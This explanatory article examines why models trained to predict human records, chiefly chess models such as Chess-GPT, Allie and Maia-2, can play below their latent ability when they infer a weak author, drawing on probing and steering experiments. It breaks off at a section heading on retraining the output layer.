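# Predictive models that perform below their ability to match a weaker author

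## Why would a model trained to predict people make their mistakes?

A *predictor* is a neural network that assigns probabilities to what comes next in a record that it did not produce, such as a chess game, a computer program or a page of text. The record's *author* is the person or program that produced it. Large language models begin as predictors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that in the first phase of training they learn to continue books, news articles, code and forum conversations from an opening segment. A model with only this training is a *base model*. One that its developer has trained further, usually to act as an assistant, is a *post-trained model*.

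A model trained to predict people has to predict their mistakes too. A chess model may therefore pick a losing move when the earlier moves look like those of beginners, but find the winning move in the same position when the players look strong. Similarly, a code model may write buggy code when the file it is completing is full of bugs. The network's *weights*, the numbers that training sets, are the same whether it performs well or badly. Poor output may therefore mean that the network can do no better, or it may be an accurate prediction of someone who would have done badly.

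### What log loss rewards

During training, the model reads a record up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next item. The penalty, called *log loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the item that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*. The penalty is 0.11 nats if the model gave that item a 90% probability, and 3.00 nats if it gave it 5%. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average penalty over a great many records.

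*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) presents Allie, a chess model trained on 91 million fast games from the website Lichess. Its loss has three terms: the log loss on the next move, the squared error in predicting how long the player would think, and the squared error in predicting who would win. All three measure prediction accuracy. None rewards the model for winning, unlike the training of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself. If a player in the records gave away a queen, Allie's loss was lower the more probability it had put on that move. Allie predicted the human move in 55.7% of 884,049 test positions, which excluded openings and rushed moves.

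Log loss also rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that players of a certain kind blunder 60% of the time in a certain kind of position. A forecast of 60% then gives the lowest average cost, and a forecast of 30% or 95% costs more. In general, if moves occur with probabilities p and the model forecasts q, the average loss is

−Σ p(move) ln q(move),

and this sum is smallest when q equals p. The minimum is usually above zero, because a player who varies is unpredictable even to a forecaster who has the right probabilities.

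### Ratings, and how a model can receive them

Chess is a convenient place to study all this because engines can grade each move and ratings can grade each player. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, fitted so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

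where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A player rated 1500 who meets one rated 1300 has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. That could mean winning 76% of games and losing the rest, or winning 60% and drawing 32%. After each game the ratings move up or down according to how far the result departed from the expectation. They have meaning only within the pool of players that produced them, so a 1500 on Lichess need not equal a 1500 from the international chess federation.

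A player's rating summarises their results but doesn't determine each move. Weak players often find good moves, and strong players sometimes blunder. So for a model that predicts moves, a skill level corresponds to a probability distribution over moves.

Some models receive the player's rating as an input, which is one form of *skill conditioning*. Zhang and colleagues place two markers at the start of each game, one per player. Each marker is a mix of a "weak" vector that stands for 500 Elo and a "strong" vector that stands for 3000, so a rating of 1500 is 60% weak and 40% strong. Maia-2, the model that Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examine in *Playing Dumb*, instead sorts players into 11 bands, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. A prompt can also condition a language model on skill, for instance by describing the writer as a world-class programmer.

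### The best forecast is a weighted average over authors

Most records come without a rating attached. The model sees only the *context*, meaning everything in the record so far, and the best forecast follows from counting. Take all the games in some vast collection that share a given context. Log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies of the next moves in those games. Now group the games by the skill s of the player to move. A fraction p(s | context) of them falls into each group, and within a group the moves occur with frequencies p(move | context, s). Adding up the groups gives

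p(move | context) = Σ_s p(s | context) · p(move | context, s).

The first factor is the *inferred skill*, a set of weights over the author's possible skill levels s. The second is what an author of that skill would play. When the record includes a rating the model can rely on, all the weight falls on one value of s and the sum has a single term.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) prove the general version in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. They consider a predictor that sees sequences from many sources, without labels identifying the source of each. Its expected log loss, averaged over the sources, equals its log loss against their mixture, so the mixture is the best predictor. They also warn against reading the formula as a fixed average, because Bayes' rule updates the weights p(s | context) with every new move, and the forecast changes with them.

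### A worked example

For example, a position might have one winning move and one tempting *blunder*, a serious mistake. (Jiao and colleagues count a move as a blunder when it lowers the player's estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points compared with the best move.) Strong players choose the winning move 90% of the time and the blunder 5%. Weak players choose the winning move 20% of the time and the blunder 60%. All other moves count as one outcome.

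If the context makes the player equally likely to be strong or weak, the predictor should still rate the winning move most likely, giving it 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 20% = 55%, compared with 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5% for the blunder.

Suppose the player has already made two errors, each three times as common among weak players as among strong ones. Each error triples the odds that the player is weak, so even odds become 9 to 1. The probability of the winning move falls to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 90% = 27%, and that of the blunder rises to 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 5% = 54.5%, so even the model's most likely move is now the blunder. This happens once the probability that the player is weak passes 68%, or odds of a little over 2 to 1.

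The table adds what each forecast costs, on average, when the player really is weak.

| Forecast | Winning move | Blunder | Other moves | Average log loss on a weak player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong player's probabilities | 90% | 5% | 5% | 2.42 nats |
| Even odds on skill | 55% | 32.5% | 12.5% | 1.21 nats |
| 9 to 1 for a weak player | 27% | 54.5% | 18.5% | 0.96 nats |
| Weak player's probabilities | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.95 nats |

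A model that always forecast what a strong player would do would have an average loss of 2.42 nats on each such move by a weak player. The weak player finds the winning move 20% of the time, for a loss of 0.105 nats, and plays something else 80% of the time, for a loss of 2.996. Forecasting with the weak player's own probabilities would reduce the average loss to 0.95 nats. Training pushes the model to eliminate this 1.47-nat difference at every such move.

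Uncertainty about the author adds far less loss. With even odds at the start, the mixture gives any complete game at least half the probability that the weak player's own forecast would give it, so the mixture's extra loss over the game can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however long the game lasts. This is a special case of a bound in Ortega and colleagues, and it relies on their assumption that the true author is among those the mixture covers.

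The model gives each move a probability, and a sampler uses these to choose one. The *temperature* setting controls how it chooses. At temperature 1, the sampler draws moves in proportion to their probabilities, and as the temperature falls towards 0, it concentrates on the most probable move. At temperature 1, the model in the example blunders 32.5% of the time with even odds and 54.5% of the time after the two errors. Near 0, it never blunders in the first case, because a low temperature removes occasional mistakes as a majority vote would, but it always blunders in the second. Zhang and colleagues ran Allie both ways. One version drew moves at temperature 1 with the rating set to the opponent's level. Another always played the top move with its rating set to 2500, to show how strong the move predictor could be without searching ahead.

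### How closely trained networks follow the formula

The derivation describes the best possible predictor, which a real network only approximates. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) explain that to match it, a network must be able to represent the right distribution and training must be able to find it. They call these assumptions unrealistic in general. They also tested networks on data for which the ideal predictor can be computed, drawn from randomly generated sources in which the next symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones. The largest networks they tried, of two different designs, matched the ideal predictor. Nobody can compute the ideal predictor for human chess or for the internet, so in those cases the formula only indicates what training favours.

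*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a small experiment in which the two factors of the formula appear in a network that was given no information about authors. Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three kinds of writer. One believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single writer, whose kind is not identified in the text. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles, each containing ten propositions, and then sampled new articles from it. About a third fitted an A writer, about a third fitted a B writer, and the rest fitted only a writer who believes everything. The samples contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's articles did, but each read like the work of one author.

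Andreas then used a *linear probe* to look for information about the author inside the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some fact from a weighted sum of *activations*, the intermediate numbers the network computes while processing an input. The probe can do little computation of its own, so when it succeeds, the network has probably already computed the fact. The probe correctly classified the kind of author for 98% of new articles from the activations at the fifth token (a token is one unit of text as the network reads it).

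A successful probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. Testing that requires changing the network's internal state. Andreas replaced the network's starting state with the average state from articles by A writers, and the network then produced A propositions 89% of the time. *Steering*, a related method, adds a vector to the activations while the network runs, without changing its weights: x′ = x + αv, where v is a direction associated with some property and α sets the strength of the change. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, used probing and steering on a chess model that had never received a rating, and found that the model contained an estimate of the players' skill.

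The encyclopedia example is simplified, with three distinct kinds of writer and articles that resemble one another, but a prompt to a language model is often unlike anything in the training data. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) addresses a version of this problem in which the prompt strings together several examples of a task. It treats the task as a hidden concept that the model infers from the examples. The model's prediction averages over the possible concepts, just as the formula above averages over skills. In the simplified setting of the paper's proof, this inference still reaches the lowest possible error as examples accumulate, provided that each example adds more information about the concept than the unfamiliar format takes away.

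Data from human chess also fit the picture, though less directly. In the worked example even a perfect forecast of the weak player costs 0.95 nats, against 0.39 for the strong one, because weak play is more scattered. *Chessformer* (2026) reports something similar for models that predict human moves. Low-rated play is inconsistent, which puts a ceiling on how well any model can predict it, and making the model larger helps little. Giving the model more of the preceding game helps, and it helps most for weaker players. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that the earlier moves carry information about the player. That is what the mixture formula would lead one to expect, but it is an interpretation of accuracy figures: earlier moves could also help in other ways, for example by showing what plan the player is following. (Strong play is harder in a different respect. It is more consistent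 but more sophisticated, and there larger models gain a good deal.)

### Displayed skill and latent skill

At temperature 1, the network in the example finds the winning move 90% of the time when the context suggests a strong player, 55% when it doesn't indicate the player's strength, and 27% when it suggests a weak player. Each figure is a *displayed skill*, which is how well the model performs in a given context with a given way of sampling its outputs. *Latent skill* is the best performance anyone can get from the network without teaching it a new ability. Drawing out this skill is called *elicitation*, and methods include better prompts, steering and light further training. The line between elicitation and teaching is not sharp, since enough further training will teach a network almost anything.

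A model's latent skill is at least as high as the skill it shows in a game, and could be any amount higher.

Andreas gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 a prompt about a person called Pat who watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt described Pat as a physicist, the model had Pat correctly predict that both would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the bowling ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why. This shows that a model can give a character a wrong answer and produce the right one within a few sentences. Andreas chose these samples to make a point, so they are weak evidence of how often this happens.

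Chess moves come with no such commentary, and the mixture formula cannot supply it, because the formula determines only the output probabilities, not the computation that produces them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a broader version of this point in April 2023, in a reply to the essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, which argues that predicting human text is harder than being a human. Christiano agreed that GPTs are best thought of as predictors, but added that the loss function alone does not determine how they do their most useful thinking.

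Two networks can make the same predictions in different ways. One might work out how good each move is in every position, then shift its probabilities towards the errors typical of the skill level it has inferred. The other might do this only when the players seem strong, and for weak players rely on a stored set of moves that beginners tend to play. If both assign the same probabilities in every context, they have the same loss, so log loss gives no reason to prefer either network.

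A network trained to predict weak players might still learn to recognize strong moves. Its capacity is limited, and evaluating the position once for all skill levels may take less of it than learning a separate routine for each. Weak players also find the winning move some of the time, 20% in the example, so predicting their play well requires some information about which move that is. But beginners may choose that move for a superficial reason, such as that it gives check, and a network can learn that reason without learning why the move wins. And if the records contain no strong play of some kind, the loss does not reward the network for discovering it.

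Jiao and colleagues turn the disagreement into two hypotheses about a model that plays as a novice. Either its internal states contain less chess knowledge, or the knowledge is still there but influences the choice of move differently. The two are hard to tell apart in ordinary language, because neither proficiency nor the relevant knowledge has an agreed measure. A chess model that takes a rating as input allows a cleaner comparison, because a researcher can change only the rating, keep the position and weights fixed, and examine the model's internal states.

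## Does a chess model that is never told ratings work them out and play to match?

Karvonen trained two versions of Chess-GPT from scratch on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and one with 16 layers and 50 million. Each game was a string of characters such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the networks learned to predict the next character. They received no ratings, rules or picture of the board, so they could infer the players' strength only from the moves.

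Both networks learned to play. In the larger one's games, 99.8% of its moves were legal, and it scored 64% against the chess engine Stockfish at its weakest setting, level 0, which plays at about 1300 Elo. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games and found that by the tenth turn none of them matched any game in the training data, so the network was not replaying memorized games.

### Reading ratings off the network

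Lichess publishes its players' ratings, so Karvonen could train a linear probe to predict a number that the network had never seen. He used activations from turns 25 to 35, because a player's strength is hard to judge earlier in the game. His first probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points, but a probe on an untrained network with random weights was off by only 215. Most of the games involve players rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range is usually close.

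He got a clearer result when he gave the probe an easier task, separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It classified 90.5% of them correctly from the 16-layer network and 88.6% from the 8-layer one. On untrained networks of the same sizes, it scored 69.3% and 70.2%, because even random weights preserve some information about the input that a probe can use. Training therefore accounts for only about 21 percentage points of the 16-layer result.

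The skill probe did best at the last layer, while probes for piece positions did best some layers earlier. Karvonen hypothesizes that the network computes the board and a range of candidate moves in parallel with its estimate of skill, and that the estimate affects the choice among those moves near the end. The order of the layers is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't prove it. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, the blog post in which he first described the model, he also warned that the probe might detect a feature that only correlates with skill, such as a player's choice of opening.

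### Adding and subtracting skill

Karvonen tested whether the network uses this information by changing it. He averaged the network's activations over 2,000 high-skill games and over 2,000 low-skill games, again at turns 25 to 35, and subtracted the second average from the first. This cancels out what the two sets of games have in common and leaves a *skill vector* that points from weak play towards strong play. He then steered the network with this vector, using a positive strength α to push towards strong play and a negative one to push towards weak play.

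He applied the vector at several layers and at every character of the game. If α is too large, the network produces illegal moves and random characters, so he checked that more than 98% of its moves were still legal. (He also built a vector from the weights of the probe. It worked about as well, raising the larger network's score after a random start to 42.2% where the averaged vector raised it to 43.2%.)

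Each network then played 5,000 games against Stockfish level 0 in each of six conditions. Games in three conditions began from the normal starting position, and games in the other three began after 20 randomly chosen moves. The table shows the network's score, with a draw counting as half a win. Karvonen stopped games that reached 90 turns and gave the win to any side that Stockfish judged ahead by more than about a pawn.

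| Network and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 16 layers, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 8 layers, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(He limited Stockfish's search differently in these games, so the 69.6% is not directly comparable with the 64% above.)

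Subtracting the vector from the larger network cut its score from 69.6% to 11.9%. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because many kinds of interference would make a network play worse, although the high rate of legal moves suggests that the damage was not general. The gains are stronger evidence. After a random start, adding the vector raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%, which arbitrary damage would be very unlikely to do.

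Karvonen tried a range of strengths and layers and reported the best result for each condition, which tends to exaggerate small effects. The 2.7-point gain from the normal start is about three times the standard error for samples of this size, so the choice of settings may account for some of it, but it could not account for a gain of 26.5 points.

### Why the vector adds so little from the normal start

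Karvonen's explanation is that the players in his training data have an average rating of 1690, which is above the network's own strength, so in an ordinary game the network is already predicting players who are better than it can imitate. Its ability limits its score, and raising its estimate of the players' skill does not help. Lowering the estimate does hurt, because the network then plays below its ability. After random moves, the estimate may have dropped below the network's ability, in which case raising it should help a great deal.

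The results for the two sizes of network fit this explanation. From the normal start, the larger network scored 20 percentage points higher than the smaller one. After random moves, they scored almost the same, 16.7% and 15.7%, as one would expect if both were imitating the same weak players. Adding the vector raised their scores to 43.2% and 31.3%. Karvonen suggests that the larger network gained more because it had more latent ability for the vector to recover.

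The comparison with 1690 is rough, however. A score of 69.6% against an opponent rated 1300 corresponds to a rating of about 1444 under the Elo formula, but 1690 is an average of Lichess ratings, which seem to be higher than those on other sites. The real gap between the network and the players it learned from could be much smaller than 250 points.

### Other reasons for playing badly after random moves

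Karvonen argues in his post about these experiments, *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, that the network plays badly after a random start because it is predicting the moves of bad players. If the first 20 moves make no sense, the players are probably not experts, so a good predictor should continue with weak moves. To check this, he ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random starts, and it labelled 99.4% of them low-skill.

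The probe's result supports his argument, but it is weaker evidence than a reader might assume from the percentage. The probe was trained on ordinary games with only two labels, so it could not flag a game as unlike its training data. Random moves resemble weak play more than strong play in most respects, so a game might get the low-skill label even if the network were failing for some other reason.

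One possibility is that random starts change any player's results. Twenty random moves can leave one side with a winning position, and the outcome then depends less on skill. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Acher (2023) tried 10 random opening moves with an OpenAI language model and found that the games quickly became lopsided, so he concluded that it made no sense to estimate a rating from them.

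After a reader raised the same objection in an online discussion of Chess-GPT, different levels of Stockfish played control games against each other, 5,000 for each condition. Level 2 scored 81.2% against level 0 from the normal start, 81.2% after 20 random moves and 77.9% after 40. Level 15 scored 65.5% against level 9 from the normal start, 72.8% after 20 random moves and 67.5% after 40. The margin of error was about one percentage point. Twenty random moves did not hurt the stronger player in either pairing, though it always had White, which may have helped it.

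The scores are another reason to doubt this explanation. If the random moves favour each side equally often, they pull both players' scores towards 50%. They could lower a player's score from 69.6% to 55%, but not to 16.7%.

The possibility that the network simply plays badly in unfamiliar positions is harder to rule out. It might track the pieces incorrectly, or what it learned might not apply. Stockfish calculates from the current position, so its control games don't show how a network trained on human games will play in a strange one.

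Chess-GPT can fail for reasons unrelated to the players' skill. Chess notation marks a check with a plus sign. In *Checking out models*, Yusuf describes how a small team removed these signs from the games given to the 8-layer network. In positions where the king was in check, the share of legal moves fell from 99.3% to 57.6%. The network had been relying on the sign and often failed to detect check from the pieces alone. Further training on 10,000 games without the signs raised the share to 92.2%. Random starts leave the notation intact, so this failure does not explain Karvonen's result, but other shortcuts might fail in positions that human players never reach.

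The skill vector is the same few lists of numbers in every game and contains nothing about the position on the board. The chess knowledge behind the extra 26.5 points must therefore have been in the network already, in a form it could apply to the strange positions that random moves produce. The vector isn't a general improvement, since it adds so little when games begin from the normal starting position. This is good evidence that the network was playing below its ability after random moves, and the most natural explanation is that it inferred the players were weak.

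Another possible explanation is that random moves push the activations out of their usual range and the skill vector happens to push them back, whatever the network has inferred about the players. A researcher could test this by adding other vectors of the same length, or a vector that points from random-start games towards ordinary games between weak players. If the vector towards weak players' games raised the score as much as the skill vector does, the inference about skill would look less important.

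### What 43.2% can be compared with

*Manipulating Chess-GPT’s World Model* reports that the vector recovered about half of the network's performance. The network's score fell from 69.6 to 16.7 after random moves, and the vector raised it to 43.2, regaining 26.5 of the 52.9 points lost. The score with the vector is 62% of the original score, but neither fraction measures how much ability the vector recovered.

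The two scores come from different starting positions, so they can't be compared directly. The 43.2% should be compared with what the same network would score after random moves if it used all its ability, but nobody knows that score. If half of the random starts were already decided, equally often for each side, a player who scores 69.6% from level positions would score 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 69.6%, or 59.8%, and 43.2% would be closer to full strength than it looks. Unfamiliar positions might lower the attainable score further. But in one of the Stockfish pairings the stronger player scored higher after random moves, so the full-strength score might even be above 69.6%.

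Scores are also not proportional to strength. Under the Elo formula, the rise from 16.7% to 43.2% corresponds to about 230 rating points, and the rise from 69.6% to 72.3% to about 23. These conversions are rough because the formula assumes that both players start with equal chances. The network can play at least well enough to score 43.2% from random starts. Karvonen says he cannot tell whether the remaining shortfall arises because the games are strange or because his method is crude.

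*Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports new games between Karvonen's model and Stockfish and gives the model an overall rating of 1301, close to Karvonen's estimate. The games tested the model's playing strength, not the probe or the skill vector.

### A joke opening and an implausible history

General language models also learn chess from game records in their training data. In September 2023, people noticed that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model that continues text rather than holding a conversation, could play decent chess. Acher estimated its rating at about 1750.

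In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) gave this model game records with a header that named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players and listed their ratings as 2900 and 2800. In one game, White played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move. A player trying to win would respond by developing their pieces, but the model brought its own king out too, which Carlini calls one of the worst possible replies.

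The example shows that an impressive header does not guarantee a good move, but it does not show that the model had inferred a weak player. Carlini guesses that people who face the Bongcloud are usually not playing a serious game and copy it, and he notes that Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura once did this. With Carlsen's name in the header, copying the joke may be an excellent prediction. The model would then be inferring mainly how seriously the players take the game, rather than how skilled they are.

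Carlini's other test is more relevant to Karvonen's question. He took chess puzzles from real Lichess games and used a program to construct other legal but very unlikely games that led to the same positions. The model solved only about half as many puzzles when it was given these games instead of the real ones.

This avoids one weakness of random starts, because the board is identical in both conditions, so the change can't give either side an advantage. Carlini suggests that the senseless moves may have led the model to predict weaker players, or may have made it lose track of the board. His results fit both explanations. Karvonen could help separate them by intervening on his own network's activations, but Carlini had only the model's outputs.

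Absurd play by the opponent does not always make the same model play badly. When Acher matched it against a program that chose its moves at random, the model won 44 of the 45 games in which it made no illegal move and drew the other. The test isn't very sensitive, though, because a player could become much weaker and still beat an opponent who moves at random.

### Stating a rating in the prompt

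Stating a different rating has changed these models' play very little in the tests so far. If the models adjust to the skill of the players, this should be the simplest way to change how they play.

Carlini suspected that the ratings in his header did not matter much, but he did not test this. Acher compared two headers for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, one for a world championship game between players rated 2885 and 2812 and one for a tournament game between players rated 2737 and 2612. Counting illegal moves as losses, he estimated the model's rating at 1742 with the first header and 1752 with the second. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 had a much larger effect, lowering the estimate to 1519. Both headers describe grandmasters, and the model plays far below that level, so one would not expect a slightly different strong rating to change its play, as with Chess-GPT from the normal start.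 A header for two beginners would have been a more informative test.

In *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (Chapman, 2024), the prompt told the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo to act as a chess tutor and suggest a move for a given game, and it included a sentence asking for play "at a 2000 elo level". Removing that sentence made very little difference to how often the model made illegal moves or how much worse its legal moves were than Stockfish's. Some other changes to the prompt's wording or format had large effects, so these measurements could detect a difference.

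Another result in the same post points the other way. When asked for the best move, the chat model did markedly better in games between people rated 1800 or more than in games between people rated below 1400. Chapman takes this as a sign that it was imitating players of different levels. That may be right, but the two sets of games also contain different positions, and good moves may be easier to find in the positions that strong players reach. Carlini's comparison does not have this problem because the board was the same throughout. Chapman also never asked for weak play, only for a rating of 2000 or for no particular rating. Asking for strong play may make no difference if the model, answering as a tutor, already gives the best move it can find.

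Feng and colleagues (2023) did test low ratings in *ChessGPT*. Their model, which is unrelated to Karvonen's despite its name, is a language model with about 3 billion parameters, trained on chess games from a wide range of ratings and on writing about chess. They varied the rating in the prompt and scored the model's moves by how often such moves led to wins in the data, on a scale where random moves get about 50. The scores were 59.4 for ratings of 700 to 1000, 58.9 for 1200 to 1500, 59.6 for 1700 to 2000 and 59.8 for 2700 to 3000, each with an uncertainty of about one point. The model's moves were no better when the prompt gave a grandmaster's rating than when it gave a beginner's. They suggest that the model may have learned an average way of playing for all ratings, and that their training did not emphasize the rating enough.

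These results don't contradict Karvonen's. A predictor can learn what a rating means only if ratings appear next to games in its training data. Even then, the rating may add little, because thirty moves by a player already reveal a good deal about their strength. A model could therefore ignore a rating in the prompt and still be quite sensitive to how the game has gone.

OpenAI's choice of training data may be another reason. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a paper by OpenAI researchers, reports that the chess games in GPT-4's pretraining data came only from players rated 1800 or higher. These games still include mistakes, but the filter removed most of the evidence of how beginners play. GPT-4 may have seen some weaker games elsewhere, such as in forum posts. If it saw few, it would have little basis for imitating a player rated 900 when a prompt describes one.

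The examples in the same paper follow the format of the pretraining data and contain only moves, with no header. If the original games looked like this, GPT-4 could not have learned from them how a stated rating relates to move quality. The disclosure is about GPT-4, but the prompts described above went to other models, whose chess data may have been different.

Chess models can learn to play at a given rating when training rewards it. Maia-2, which Jiao and colleagues studied, does this using a separate rating input. *UniMaia* (2026) presents a model that follows prompts in ordinary language, which state each player's rating and sometimes call the player a beginner.

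## What changes inside a chess model when it is told to play as a weaker player?

Chess-GPT had to infer the players' strength from their moves, while Maia-2, Allie and Maia-3, which also learned to predict human moves on Lichess, receive the players' ratings as an input.

### How the rating enters the network

The first Maia models had no rating input. They were nine separate networks, one for each rating level from 1100 to 1900 (Maia Chess, *maia v1*). Because the networks learned independently, their predictions could differ erratically between neighbouring levels. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) shows a puzzle with a checkmate in one move that the 1100 network finds and the 1700 network misses.

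Maia-2 is a single network for all ratings. Its first stage scans the board for local patterns and turns it into eight grids of numbers. Two transformer blocks then combine the grids using *attention*. In this step each grid produces two vectors, a query and a key, and takes more information from the grids whose keys match its query. Maia-2 has a learned vector e for each of its 11 rating categories, and it adds the vectors of the two players to the queries:

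Q′ = Q + (e_player ⊕ e_opponent) W,

where ⊕ joins the two vectors end to end and W is a learned matrix. The *output layer*, a single linear layer at the end, converts the result into a score for every move.

Neither the first stage of Maia-2 nor its output layer receives the rating. The rating can change how the model combines the features of the board, but not which features the first stage extracts. Maia-2 receives the current position but not the earlier moves, so it can't estimate the players' skill from those moves as Chess-GPT does.

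Changing the player's rating changes Maia-2's preferred move in at most 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's rating does so in at most 6%. In the checkmate puzzle, the probability of the winning move rises steadily from 0.22 at a rating of 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the move becomes the model's top choice at 1500. Tang and colleagues also found that the model's average blunder rate falls smoothly as the rating rises.

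Allie and Maia-3 treat the rating as a continuous quantity by mixing a weak vector with a strong one. Allie places the mixed vector at the start of the game. Maia-3, the model presented in *Chessformer*, mixes in the same way but sets the endpoints at 0 and 5000, so a rating of 1500 is 70% weak and 30% strong. It attaches both players' mixed vectors to each of the 64 squares, so both ratings are available from the first layer onwards.

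On the test positions that Zhang and colleagues assembled for Allie, Maia-3's top choice matches the human move 57.1% of the time. Allie reaches 55.7%, or 55.9% when it searches ahead, and Maia-2 reaches 52.0%.

The rating input works less well for strong players. Zhang and colleagues had Allie play people on Lichess with its rating set to match each opponent. Against opponents rated about 1100 it performed like a player rated 1134, but against opponents rated about 2500 it performed like one rated 2136. Always choosing the top move at a setting of 2500 raised this to 2260, and letting Allie search ahead raised it to 2528. Without search, Allie lacks the ability to play at a grandmaster's rating. At low ratings it could play better, since the same weights play better when the rating is set higher.

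### Two hypotheses and the positions that test them

Jiao and colleagues' first hypothesis is that a novice setting leaves less knowledge in the activations. If so, a fact such as "this knight is under attack" should be harder to read from Maia-2's activations at a rating of 1100 than at 2000. Their second hypothesis is that the knowledge remains but the network uses it differently. In that case, the fact should be just as readable at 1100 but have less influence on the move.

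To test this, they ran Maia-2 on Lichess positions at all 11 rating settings, giving both players the same rating. They kept the positions in which the model chooses a worse move at low ratings, switches to the best move as the rating rises, and never switches back. There were 2.28 million of these *transitional* positions. They then kept only those in which the move at the lowest rating is a blunder, which left 1.15 million.

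Because of how these positions were selected, Maia-2 gets every one wrong at the lowest rating setting and right at the highest. Setting the rating to 2000 is therefore enough to show that the weights can produce the best move, without a probe. The experiments address the narrower question of how much of what the best move requires is still present in the activations when the rating is low.

The selection also excludes positions that Maia-2 gets wrong at every rating, most likely because it lacks the knowledge to get them right. Tang and colleagues found that about 22% of positions are transitional for Maia-2. If the two datasets are comparable, the blunder requirement reduces this to roughly one position in nine. The findings therefore concern a minority of positions, but they are the ones where the rating makes the most difference.

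### Reading chess concepts at each rating

Jiao and colleagues wrote programs that check a position for 172 concepts. Of these, 128 concern control of a square, for example whether the opponent has a piece on e4 with more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins, danger to the king and whether a player still has both bishops. For each concept, they collected up to 5,000 positions that have it and the same number that lack it. They then trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each rating and after each of the two transformer blocks.

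The probes were correct about 96% of the time on new positions, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy barely depended on the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 rating settings was 0.57 percentage points.

The network could represent a concept one way for beginners and another way for experts, and training a separate probe for each rating might hide that difference. Jiao and colleagues checked for this by testing each probe on the activations from every other rating. Average accuracy fell by only about 0.4 points, and probes trained at the highest rating still scored about 93% at the lowest. The activations shift slightly with the rating, but the same probe works at every rating.

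This is good evidence against the first hypothesis for the concepts tested, but Maia-2's design makes the result less surprising. The first stage produces most of the description of the board, and it can't respond to the rating. Each transformer block then adds its results to what it received instead of replacing it. Some of what the probes read may therefore be information that the rating could not have affected. Probes on an untrained network, like those Karvonen used as a baseline, would show how much of the 96% comes from training, but Jiao and colleagues don't report any.

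The choice of concepts matters even more. A program can decide whether each of the 172 concepts applies by checking the current board, without looking ahead. A beginner may see that a bishop is under attack and still lose it, because the move that appears to save it fails two moves later. A network could represent every fact about the current board equally well at all ratings and still look ahead less at low ones. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest testing concepts that depend on several moves.

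An earlier experiment on the same model suggests that some knowledge does vary with the rating. Tang and colleagues probed Maia-2 for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position and for the bonuses and penalties Stockfish gives to White's pieces. Both were easier to read after the attention blocks at higher ratings. Two simpler concepts, having both bishops and being able to capture the opponent's queen, were about equally easy to read at every rating.

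Those two simpler concepts are also among the 172, so the papers' findings agree where they overlap. The evaluations are not on the list, because Jiao and colleagues excluded any label that requires an engine's search. Together, the results suggest that Maia-2 represents plain facts about the board equally well at every rating, but that at low ratings it represents less clearly which side stands better and by how much.

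Another possible reason for the difference in evaluations is that the same activations also feed a part of Maia-2 that predicts who will win. A small advantage probably decides fewer games between beginners than between experts, so a precise evaluation is less useful for predicting results when the rating is low. The evaluation could then become harder to read from the activations without affecting the choice of move.

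### How a fact can be readable and still not affect the move

Even when a probe can read a fact from Maia-2's activations, Maia-2 may not use that fact. Suppose the activations contained just two numbers. The first, t, is 1 if the opponent is attacking one of the player's pieces and 0 otherwise. The second, r, is 0 when the model plays as a beginner and 1 when it plays as an expert. The output layer scores defending the piece at t + r and attacking elsewhere at 1.5.

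When there is a threat, the expert setting scores defence at 2 and defends, while the beginner setting scores it at 1 and attacks, losing the piece. A probe would read t perfectly in both cases. This is a simple example of the second hypothesis, in which both settings represent the threat equally well but it doesn't decide the beginner's move.

If someone changes the output layer so that defence scores 2t + r, the model uses information it already contained to defend at both settings when there is a threat and attack at both when there isn't.

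But if defence scored t + r + 2, the model would always defend, whether or not anything was under attack. It would then defend correctly whenever there was a threat, so the two new layers would look equally good on a test that contained only threatened positions.

### Retraining the output layer

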